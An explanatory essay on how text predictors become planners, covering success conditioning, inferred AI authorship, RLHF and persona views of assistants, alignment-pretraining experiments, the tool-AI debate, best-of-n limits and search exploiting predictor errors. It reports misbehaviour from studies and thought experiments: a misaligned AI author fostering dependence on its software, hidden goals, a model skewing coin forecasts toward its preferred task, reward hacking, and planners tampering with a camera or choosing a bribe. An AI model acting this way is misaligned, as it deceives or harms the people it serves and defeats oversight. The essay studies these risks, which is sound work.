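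But the predictor would choose the second week's treatment better than those doctors did. If it conditioned on recovery again that week, it would follow C with A 58 per cent of the time. It would then cure 64 per cent of the patients it started on C and about 58 per cent of those it started on A. Its first choice is poor because it forecasts recovery as if the doctors, who are less competent, would make the second choice.

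Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, so

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

A model that conditions on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet it would win every time if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more diamonds, as the players did in every winning game that started that way. A larger model trained on more of the same games would start with a heart just as often, because the smaller model already predicts the players correctly.

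### Training on the model's own results

Both failures shrink if developers let the model act, record what happens, and train it on the new records. When the model opens boxes at random, it finds a frog half the time, so the new data no longer link its choice to the prize. In the card game, the new data show that the model wins every game it starts with a diamond. Each round of retraining and conditioning on winning again doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5.

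Douglas and colleagues tested the repair of delusions on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed to try again, so the model learned to expect success after flipping the last switches even when it was guessing. Further training on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, reduced a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. A model would score about 1.39 if it were certain of an event with a one-in-four chance. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model that learned only from random play opened 0.05 per cent, so most of the first model's skill came from predicting experts.

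The incoherence experiment used a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The transformer played against random moves while conditioned on victory, and was then trained on those games twice. The table gives its average score when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model | Without a condition | Conditioning on victory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 0.71 |
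| After one round of further training | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| After two rounds | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The measured difference between the conditioned and unconditioned policies was 4.48 at first, then 4.05 and 4.63. Because it did not fall steadily, the experiment is stronger evidence that the model's play improved than that it became more coherent. The theory guarantees coherence only in the limit of many rounds. After two rounds, the model played better without a condition than the original model did when conditioned on victory. Training had moved some of the objective, which was at first only in the condition, into the weights.

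In the limit, repeated conditioning of this kind produces a planner's policy. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, in a broad class of problems, it approaches the best policy available, provided the starting policy gives every necessary action some probability. Progress can be slow. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and one round of conditioning raises a random chooser's success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. It would take about 230 rounds for the chooser to pick the better option 99 per cent of the time. At the clinic, one round raises the recovery rate from 55 to 61 per cent, and ten rounds raise it to 72 per cent.

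The selection also accumulates over rounds. For a single choice, ten rounds have the same effect as conditioning once on ten successes in a row. Suppose a harmful plan starts with a probability of one in a million and always succeeds, while ordinary plans succeed half the time. The harmful plan's odds double every round, and after twenty rounds it is more probable than all the others combined. Success had a probability of at least one half in every round, so someone who checked the limit on harm separately for each round would have seen little cause for concern.

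Developers could instead monitor the total change in the model's policy. Russo proves that the size of this change, on a particular measure, equals the first-order gain in the success rate relative to its starting level. Developers can therefore estimate roughly how much a round optimised the model by comparing it before and after, without running a new trial.

Douglas and colleagues suggest leaving some of these failures uncorrected, so that a model simulates agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can control or which long plans they could complete. This protection would last only until someone trained the model on its own successful outputs. Russo describes doing this as a core part of how developers now train language models after pretraining.

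## What a predictor infers about the author of the text it is asked for

Conditioning on a success makes its usual causes more probable. For an excellent piece of writing, one of those causes is a capable author. To continue such a text, a predictor must estimate who could have written it, so a request for better work can change whose work it imitates.

### Asking for the work of careful people

Hubinger and colleagues propose using a language model to produce research that nobody has done yet, such as research on AI safety. They treat the model as a predictor of what its "cameras" will record, where the cameras are whatever procedure collected its training text. A user supplies the beginning of a document, and the model predicts the rest as if the document existed in the world. If the beginning indicates that careful people wrote the document, the rest should contain the plans and judgements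 those people would make, and the predictor needs no goals of its own.

Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what an article with that title would say. When the text was labelled as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. This is no evidence that the model had one, because it was predicting the text of such a report, and the report could be wrong.

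Requests like these are observation conditionals, which restrict the prediction to cases where a camera records something or somebody writes it, whether or not it is true. The model works backwards from the observation to the states of the world that could have produced it, then forwards to what those states would produce next. Suppose the observation is a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but if its information includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake becomes a more likely explanation.

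*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more recent example of this backward inference. Claude Opus 4.6 received a one-line request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation. It closed the quotation marks and continued with the settings found at the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file where programmers keep code and notes, instead of writing a poem. Apparently, the request on its own was most likely to appear inside such a file.

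### How a request for better work brings in an AI author

The author of an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly a person in 1990 and almost certainly a program by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in any field where AI overtakes people. It may be under way in forecasting, where an AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026.

Suppose the clinic, whose best plan cures 76 per cent of patients, asks a predictor for a medical paper that describes a complete cure. The predictor considers three kinds of author. All the numbers are invented:

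| | People | Well-behaved AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of this year's papers | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that one of their papers is good | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Probable author of a good paper | 94.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Chance that one of their papers describes a complete cure | 0.001% | 10% | 10% |
| Probable author of a complete cure | 0.9% | 90.1% | 9.0% |

Bayes' rule gives the probable authors. If the clinic asks only for a good paper, people remain by far the most likely authors. If it asks for a complete cure, the probability that a misaligned AI is the author rises 90-fold, from 0.1 to 9 per cent, which makes it about ten times as likely as a person. The limit on harm from conditioning is higher, at 90 per cent, because only about one paper in 900 describes a complete cure.

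An accurate predictor asked for a paper writes what the probable author would have written. If that author is a misaligned AI, the paper might describe a treatment that works but makes hospitals dependent on software the AI controls. This can happen even if the predictor has no such goal and its engineers don't intend it. The AI doesn't have to exist either, as long as the predictor gives some probability to its existence. A misaligned AI might also expect people to ask predictors for breakthroughs, and publish papers with those requests in mind. If it wrote a complete cure every time, the probability that it was the author would rise to 50 per cent.

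Asking for a paper from the future has two opposing effects. Suppose that in ten years people write 60 per cent of papers, well-behaved AIs write 30 per cent and misaligned AIs write 10 per cent. Suppose also that people have made progress, so one of their papers is 100 times as likely to describe a complete cure as one written today. The probability of a misaligned author is still 25 per cent.

In the table, the probability that the author is misaligned never exceeds one in eleven, however hard the request, because well-behaved AIs are ten times as common as misaligned ones and just as capable. The danger therefore depends mostly on the probability the predictor assigns to advanced AIs being misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking a predictor for the research is probably safe if advanced AIs will probably be safe, but dangerous if they will probably be misaligned, which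 is when people need the research much more.

A predictor can be dangerous without being as capable as the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow. But a poor imitation would presumably contain a worse plan, so the threat grows with the predictor's own ability to plan.

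Hubinger and colleagues give only thin evidence that models infer who wrote a text. They had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI and then complete a sentence naming its author, and it answered "an AI writer". When the sentence came before the article, it answered "Sophia". This suggests that the model inferred the author from the text, but it is a single example, and instruction training may have taught the model to call itself an AI. They also doubt that models of that time predicted the future when users asked for text from the future. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, even if it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Their best guess is that the models wrote present-day texts that pretended to come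 from the future.

### What it costs to exclude AI authors

Specifying a human author does not rule out an AI author, because the name on a paper is only evidence of who wrote it. An AI can sign as a person or persuade a person to write what it wants. Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. However, a few overlooked documents would contradict that rule, and nobody knows how to make sure that a model learns it.

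Developers could also train only on text from before capable AI existed and ask only about that period. An AI author would then be very improbable, but the model would have less data and could answer fewer useful questions. A model trained on later text can still answer questions about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But its training text shows that no such war took place, so it may infer that the document is fiction or that somebody is deceiving it.

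Another option is to describe a future in which advanced AI is unlikely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This works only if the description is fairly probable. If it is too improbable, a condition meant to exclude AI can make an AI author more likely. Suppose the clinic asks for a complete cure that people discover after such a disaster, and the predictor gives a probability of one in 100,000 that a misaligned superintelligence already exists in secret and would fake whatever the clinic describes. If the disaster has a probability of one in ten and the discovery then has a probability of one in 100, the probability of a real discovery by people after the disaster is one in 1,000, and the secret AI accounts for about 1 per cent of cases. If the disaster and the discovery each have a probability of one in 1,000, that falls to one in a million,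 and the secret AI accounts for 91 per cent.

Users could accept AI authors and try to make them well-behaved by describing a world in which developers build AI using a safe method, but users would need a good idea of what that method is. Users could also accept only proofs that a computer can check, but very little useful work takes that form.

Splitting a project into modest questions keeps each one plausible, but the risk accumulates. If each question has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a misaligned author, the table's figure for the good paper, a project of 200 questions has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The risks might not be independent. If the predictor is certain whether capable AIs are misaligned, and only its users are unsure, the author will be the same kind every time and further questions add no risk.

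None of these remedies works at every level of ability. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years, because beyond that an AI is the only plausible author. They hope that work below this limit will be enough to make more capable systems safe. They also advise users never to ask for more than the model can do, since a harder request makes an AI author more probable without improving the work. A user could try less and less probable requests until the answers stop improving.

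### Assistants as characters

Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking a predictor what an AI would write, but AI assistants work this way. Developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further to write an AI's side of a conversation. This stage, called post-training, often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's ratings of replies. The analysis of authors applies to these systems only if they are still predictors after post-training.

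According to what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, post-training leaves the predictor in place and builds a condition into it, such as that readers approve of the reply. They cite a proof by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues about training that penalises departures from the original model. At the optimum, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

P(reply) × e^(reward/β),

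where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Levine's formula for planning as inference, with the reward acting as evidence, so a very small β likewise amounts to ordinary optimisation.

Real training doesn't necessarily reach this optimum. Post-trained models often settle on a few answers even when others would score equally well, which would not happen if they followed the formula. Ratings also don't determine which condition the model learns, because a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful could earn the same scores. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is false and post-training has produced an agent with its own objective, choosing the condition carefully offers no protection.

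Marks and colleagues defend a related view, the persona selection model, in which training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They offer evidence for this idea, which they say others had before them. The short public version, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, describes the user as talking to a character in an AI-generated story.

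Some of this evidence concerns how models generalise. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin speaking German. In another experiment, a model began to express a wish to harm people after it was trained to write insecure code in response to requests that didn't ask for it. The same code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. The character view explains the difference as an inference about the author, who is probably malicious if they add security flaws secretly but probably just following instructions if they were asked to add them.

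The character's traits can also come from fiction. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded this goal.

### Training on text about AI

If assistants take traits from the AIs they have read about, changing that reading should change how they behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding about 9 per cent of the documents and sampling others again. Two more received ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents,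 including news articles, research papers and stories. One of these models read about AIs that chose harmful actions, and the other read about AIs that chose good ones and explained why.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions were drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

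| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect, which extends to questions without matching documents. The bad examples have a much weaker effect. Random answers would give 50 per cent, so the added documents left the model with little preference either way rather than a tendency to misbehave. They had no effect on the textbook questions.

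All four models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the questions with matching documents, and the model trained with good examples did so on 9 per cent. The model trained with bad examples did so less often than the one trained on ordinary text, which counts against Marks and colleagues' use of the experiment as evidence that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign. Tice and colleagues did find lasting increases in misalignment when they added bad examples late in training. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

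Good examples also worked when added late. With 500 million tokens of them added at the end, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were present throughout. Training on good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Their models were also too weak for tests in which an AI carries out a long task, so the results show which of two actions a model picks, not how it would act.

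*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports the related finding that training models on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) makes them do it. The paper suggests filtering out text that predicts AI will be dangerous, perhaps only for a version of the model that helps with safety research, since filtering could make the model less capable. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering.

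Adding such examples is similar to the remedy of making AI authors well-behaved, but it is done during training instead of in the request. In the clinic's table, it would raise the number of well-behaved AIs for each misaligned one. But the documents are invented, and a more accurate predictor might recognise that developers wrote them to influence it. It would then base its expectations of advanced AIs on other evidence, so the protection might be weakest in the most accurate predictors.

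### Signs that post-training adds something else

The strongest evidence against treating assistants as pure predictors is a coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user promises to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it as the user. A predictor should give each side about 50 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the result that led to its preferred task, including when that result was tails. Before post-training, the same model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

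So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The character view could still hold if the model predicts a whole story in which events turn out well for the Assistant, but the model would still be predicting the coin poorly. If a clinic asked such a model how likely a treatment was to work, the answer might reflect what the Assistant preferred.

Marks and colleagues describe several ways goals could exist outside the character. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it, and examining the Assistant's personality would not reveal this. A more extreme possibility is that the model itself is an agent with alien goals and only plays the part of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues take the continuation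 of the cat request as evidence against this, because post-trained models mostly write like ordinary predictors outside conversations. That evidence is weak, since an agent that hid its goals in conversations could also hide them elsewhere.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character view will remain as useful. One argument for the view is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already had, which they think may become less true as post-training grows. Networks can learn to play chess at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating human characters, so enough post-training could presumably build new planning abilities in a language model too. Post-training already expanded substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that the view predicted assistants' behaviour any less well, though they describe this as an intuitive impression.

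## How repeated questions turn a predictor into a planner

Planning can be in a network's weights, in the wording of a single question, or in a program that sends a predictor many ordinary questions. The program repeatedly generates an action, queries the predictor about what would follow, scores the answer and keeps the best action so far. The clinic's four-line loop did this for nine treatment plans. With a predictor that can answer questions in plain language, the same loop works on almost any problem.

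Suppose a charity has to get vaccines to a mountain district by Friday, and its program queries a predictor about each proposed plan. (The numbers here are invented.) The predictor assigns a 70 per cent chance of on-time delivery to a truck on the main road, 78 per cent to a truck that leaves at night, and 92 per cent to a plan that includes bribing a customs officer to skip an inspection. All three forecasts may be accurate, and the third would be just as useful to someone trying to prevent bribery. But if the program scores plans only on whether the vaccines arrive in time, it will select the plan with the bribe.

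The loop as a whole is a planner, even though the predictor has no objective and recommends nothing. Inspecting the predictor would not reveal the loop's objective, which is in the score. Making the predictor more honest wouldn't help either, since honest forecasts make the loop a better planner.

### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something very close to this loop as a safer way to build advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his argument at length. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to take it. Karnofsky used "agent" for a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then executes it. A "tool" makes the same calculation but summarises the result for the user, along with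 other actions that scored well. It treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it reports this, and a person decides whether to collect them. Karnofsky argued that most software already works like this, and that wherever calculation and execution are separate steps, programmers can leave out the execution.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reproduces Karnofsky's sketch of the program, which runs through every possible action, predicts the outcome, applies a utility function and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky counted four parts that Karnofsky named without explaining how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good actions without trying them all, and explaining the result.

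Finding good actions can be hard even when predicting their results is easy. Anyone can predict what a turn of a Rubik's cube does. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20. He concluded that a tool that planned better than people would have to be able to do original research into how to search. The plan it chose would depend on which plans its search found easily as well as on the utility function.

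A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that the prediction step is also ambiguous, because "What happens if people carry out this plan?" and "What happens if this program recommends this plan?" can have different answers.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* asks whether people would keep using tool AIs even if they could build them. Its first argument is economic. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed, so requiring approval is a crippling handicap in a business like high-frequency trading. Its second argument is that agents also predict better, because they can choose their own data, experiments and computations. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as any tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking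 for the best plan within its owner's resources may find that the best plan uses the AI itself, since the AI is the owner's most capable resource.

These arguments don't show that a predictor acquires goals. Gwern's second argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and gives little evidence about which is cheaper to train or easier to make safe. The economic pressure is on the people who write the scaffold. Karnofsky was right that they can leave out the execution step, but adding it back takes about one line of code. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise says that laboratories make their systems agentic for business reasons. *llms as a planning overhang* considers slowing down tool-like planners while speeding up agents, so that there isn't already a large stock of planning ability for the first influential agents to use.

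### What the loop costs

If the vaccine delivery involves six decisions with ten options each, there are a million possible plans. A program that proposes plans at random needs an average of 1/p proposals to find a suitable one, where p is the probability that any given proposal is suitable. That means about a million proposals to find one particular plan, or a thousand if one plan in a thousand is good enough.

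Chance events increase the computation needed, because the best later decision depends on what happens first. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, show how to plan under chance using only queries to a simulator. The simulator takes a situation and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next situation. Their algorithm tries each of k actions C times, then does the same from every resulting situation, to a depth of H steps. Working backwards from the end, it averages the results for each action in each situation and keeps the highest average.

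With k actions, C samples of each and H steps of planning, the number of queries grows roughly as (kC)^H. It doesn't depend on how many situations are possible, because the planner only needs the average value of what follows an action, which it can estimate from a sample. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of steps, which Kearns and colleagues show is unavoidable without further assumptions. With three actions and ten samples of each, planning one step ahead takes 30 queries, two steps take about 900, and six take over 700 million.

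Guaranteeing near-optimal results takes far more queries. In a problem with two actions, for example, a reward might lose half its value with each step of delay. To come within 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward, the formula requires about 27 million samples of each action at each point and a depth of nine steps. That is on the order of 10^69 queries, so nobody plans this way in practice.

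Scoring unfinished plans can eliminate most of the queries. If the charity could tell after each decision how good its position was, it would need only ten queries for each of the six decisions, or 60 in all. But a reliable score is hard to get. At the clinic, for example, the plan with the best chance after one week was not the best plan.

The other way to use fewer queries is to propose better plans. The proposer, which generates the candidate actions, could be a person, a random number generator or a language model. The table shows the effect of making the proposer more likely to pick the right option at each of the six decisions.

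| Chance of the right option at each decision | Chance of the whole plan | Average number of proposals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,372 | 1,372 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | 64 |
| 80% | 1 in 3.8 | 3.8 |

A modest improvement at each decision saves an enormous number of queries. Gwern makes a similar point about a robot arm, whose random movements would probably include no successful grips, so the search has to concentrate on movements that have come close. A language model is trained on text about how people organise deliveries, so it starts with many of the results of their planning. A query limit that would stop a random search may therefore not affect a program that gets its proposals from a language model.

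### How much selection the loop applies

In its simplest form, the loop is what researchers call best-of-n sampling. A program draws n replies from a language model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse how far this moves the output from what the model would have written. They use the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the selection made each reply and averages it over the replies the program returns. They prove that

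KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. The limit is 1.84 for 16 replies and 5.91 for 1,000. Earlier papers had treated the right-hand side as the exact value. It is close to exact when the model rarely writes the same reply twice, but it can be much too high. If a model has only two possible replies, each with a probability of one half, selection can at most double the probability of the better one. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many replies the program draws.

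An average can hide a large increase in the probability of one harmful reply, but that increase is also limited. The program can only return a reply it has drawn, and the chance that a particular reply appears among n draws is at most n times its chance on a single draw. If the program chooses among 1,000 proposals, a harmful reply with a one-in-a-million chance on a single draw therefore has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being returned. Conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand success gives the same limit. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which cover a family of divergences, also approach this n-fold limit.

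The benefit of drawing more replies soon levels off. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected reply scores higher than a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This maximum is 94 per cent with 16 replies and 99.9 per cent with 1,000. Going from 16 to 1,000 replies raises it by only about six percentage points, but allows the probability of a harm to grow by a further factor of 62.

The n-fold limit applies to one selection among complete plans. A program that selects at every step can apply far more pressure with the same number of proposals, so the number of proposals alone doesn't show how safe a program is. Suppose a harmful plan needs one particular option out of ten at each of six decisions, and the score favours that option every time. If the program draws 60 complete plans at random and keeps the best, it returns the harmful one about 0.006 per cent of the time. If it instead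 draws ten random options at each decision and keeps the best, it still makes 60 proposals but returns the harmful plan 7.6 per cent of the time. The limits multiply across decisions, as they do for a quantilizer's repeated choices, so six tenfold limits allow up to a millionfold increase in the harmful plan's probability.

### Why the proposer matters for safety

In all these limits, the proposer supplies the base distribution, so harmful plans must be rare among its suggestions. Suppose the charity's proposer includes the bribe in 2 per cent of its plans and the bribe always gets the highest score. With 16 proposals, the program returns the bribe 28 per cent of the time.

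Developers can also train the proposer on the plans that won, which is how Leela's policy network learned from its search. The proposer then learns to suggest such plans immediately, which saves queries later. In the charity's case, one round of this training would raise the share of proposed plans that include the bribe from 2 to 28 per cent. Selecting among 16 plans again would then return one with the bribe 99 per cent of the time, because selection accumulates over rounds, as it does with repeated conditioning.

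After enough training of this kind, the proposer plans by itself, and the predictor only checks its plans. A safety argument that covers the predictor and the number of queries would then leave out the component that does most of the planning. A proposer that learned only from human writing is easier to trust, though it inherits the writers' habits. Yudkowsky remarked that a tool's answer depends on what its search can easily find, and the same is true here. If several plans score well enough, the proposer largely determines which of them the user receives.

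### Language models in the loop

Several systems use a language model as the world model. One is RAP, short for "reasoning via planning", which was introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). In RAP, the same language model proposes actions, predicts the state each would lead to, and scores the actions, while a Monte Carlo tree search selects which line to explore next. The search uses only the model's predictions, not the real environment. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the scores combine how likely an action is with how much progress it makes. RAP performed strongly on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and on logical reasoning.

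When a single model fills every role, it may make the same mistakes in judging as in predicting. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses separate models to help small agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agent proposes several next steps, such as a search or a page to open. A simulator predicts what each step would return, and a value estimator scores how promising the research would look with that result added. Only the highest-scoring step runs on the real web, and the agent receives only the real result.

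The simulator learned from 700,000 real pairs of tool calls and responses. The estimator learned from a million examples of research in progress, each labelled with whether the final answer was correct and how many steps remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GAIA, a test of questions that require reasoning and tool use. In the third column, the estimator scored the proposed steps without any prediction of their results.

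| Agent's model | No search | 4 candidates, no predictions | 4 candidates with predictions | 32 candidates with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.3 | 31.1 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.3 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 68.9 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

With four candidates, the predictions added between 0.9 and 5.8 points for these models. Zhou and colleagues explain that the value of a search depends on the pages behind it, which the agent can't see when it chooses. Much of the gain for the small models came from the estimator and from considering more candidates. A version of RAP with the same two small models didn't produce similar gains. Averaged over the benchmarks, it scored 8.0 per cent with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 8.3 without any search and 18.8 for Seer with four candidates.

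Seer's simulator is a pure predictor with its own training signal. It learned to reproduce tool responses, including those from research that ended in a wrong answer, and was not rewarded for helping an agent succeed. Zhou and colleagues then attached it, unchanged, to eight agents. With 32 candidates, the combined system beat the unaided agent in 36 of 40 comparisons. Separate training may well have kept goals out of the simulator, but the simulator was still useful as part of a planner.

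### How search finds a model's errors

Two of the models in the table did worse with 32 candidates than with four. Across all eight agents and five benchmarks, 32 was not the best width in 14 of 40 cases. Zhou and colleagues think a wider search is more likely to pick a branch that the estimator overrates. They tested this by comparing the estimator's choices with those of GPT-5.5, which had been given the correct answers. In one setting, the two agreed 31 per cent of the time with four candidates and never with 16 or 32. But agreement would fall even if the estimator chose at random, from 25 per cent with four distinct candidates to 3 per cent with 32, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy.

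Any program that picks the highest of many noisy forecasts tends to pick one that is too high, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose every plan has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the predictor's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest forecast will be about 58 per cent among ten plans, 66 per cent among a thousand, and 74 per cent among a million.

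A predictor that was well calibrated on these plans would have allowed for this noise by keeping its forecasts closer to 50 per cent. But training calibrates a predictor on the cases in its data, and a search tends to move towards plans unlike those cases. For example, a treatment might appear in one of every 10,000 clinic records, and the predictor might give it a 95 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 5 per cent. This mistake adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average error over the records, but a program searching for the best treatment will choose it. Even if engineers halved the predictor's error on all the common treatments, the program would still make the same bad choice.

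A lower average prediction error does not necessarily lead to better decisions. If every forecast is within five points of the truth, the chosen plan is at most ten points worse than the best plan, because the predictor can overrate the chosen plan by at most five points and underrate the best plan by at most five. A small average error over past data does not guarantee such a limit.

Robots that plan through learned models of what their cameras will see face the same problem, and their planners can fail in other ways too. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners for simulated control tasks that look several steps ahead, carry out only the first few steps and then plan again. Scoring each plan by where it ended made good models look bad, because the planner never carried out the last steps. Scoring only the part it would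 carry out fixed the results on two tasks. On a deceptive navigation task with a far door, planning with the best single score based on the model's internal representation succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time. An interface that used intermediate waypoints and a local controller succeeded 78.8 to 92.7 per cent of the time, which showed that the learned representation was usable and that the failure was in how the planner used it.

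Search can also exploit a predictor that makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe such a case in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond. Suppose posting a guard gives a 95 per cent chance that the diamond stays in the vault and in view. Hanging a picture in front of the lens gives a 99 per cent chance that the camera shows a diamond, but does nothing to stop thieves. A program that chooses the plan with the highest forecast chance of showing a diamond will hang the picture.

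Here a better predictor makes things worse, because it predicts more reliably which kinds of tampering will work. Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning directly with such a predictor would probably require access to its latent knowledge, meaning what it represents about the diamond rather than the image.

### Limiting the questions

Operators could try to prevent planning by limiting what people and programs may ask, for example by allowing only a few queries. This works against random search, but four candidates per step were enough to double the accuracy of Seer's smallest agent. A limit per user also fails if several users share their results. Operators still have a reason to keep the number low because of the n-fold limit on harm, provided that they count every selection and know how often the proposer suggests something harmful.

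Operators could also forbid questions about actions. A weather service that only forecasts tomorrow's storms from today's measurements doesn't let a shipping company test the effects of its own decisions. This rule is hard to enforce with a language model, because a user can write "the truck left at midnight" into the text as though it had already happened. Even if operators accepted only verified records of real events, a clinic could request forecasts for thousands of real patients and compare those who had received treatment A with those who had received C. The comparison would be a poor guide to the effects of treatment if doctors gave C to sicker patients, but the clinic could still use it to rank the options. The rule would also exclude most of the questions that make a general predictor valuable.

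Karnofsky's preferred safeguard was to let a person choose among the options. How much this achieves depends on how many options the program has already discarded. If it reduces a million plans to five and a person picks one, the program has contributed 17.6 bits of selection and the person 2.3. All five may share a flaw that the person can't see. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess computer whose full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If the user adds "easy to understand" to the score, the program starts to select explanations for their effect on the reader.

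People may also become worse at choosing as the system improves. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters picked the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes. Human choice is most useful where people can judge the options independently, or where they can reject a plan for reasons that nobody included in the score, such as the bribe, which the charity's director would probably notice.

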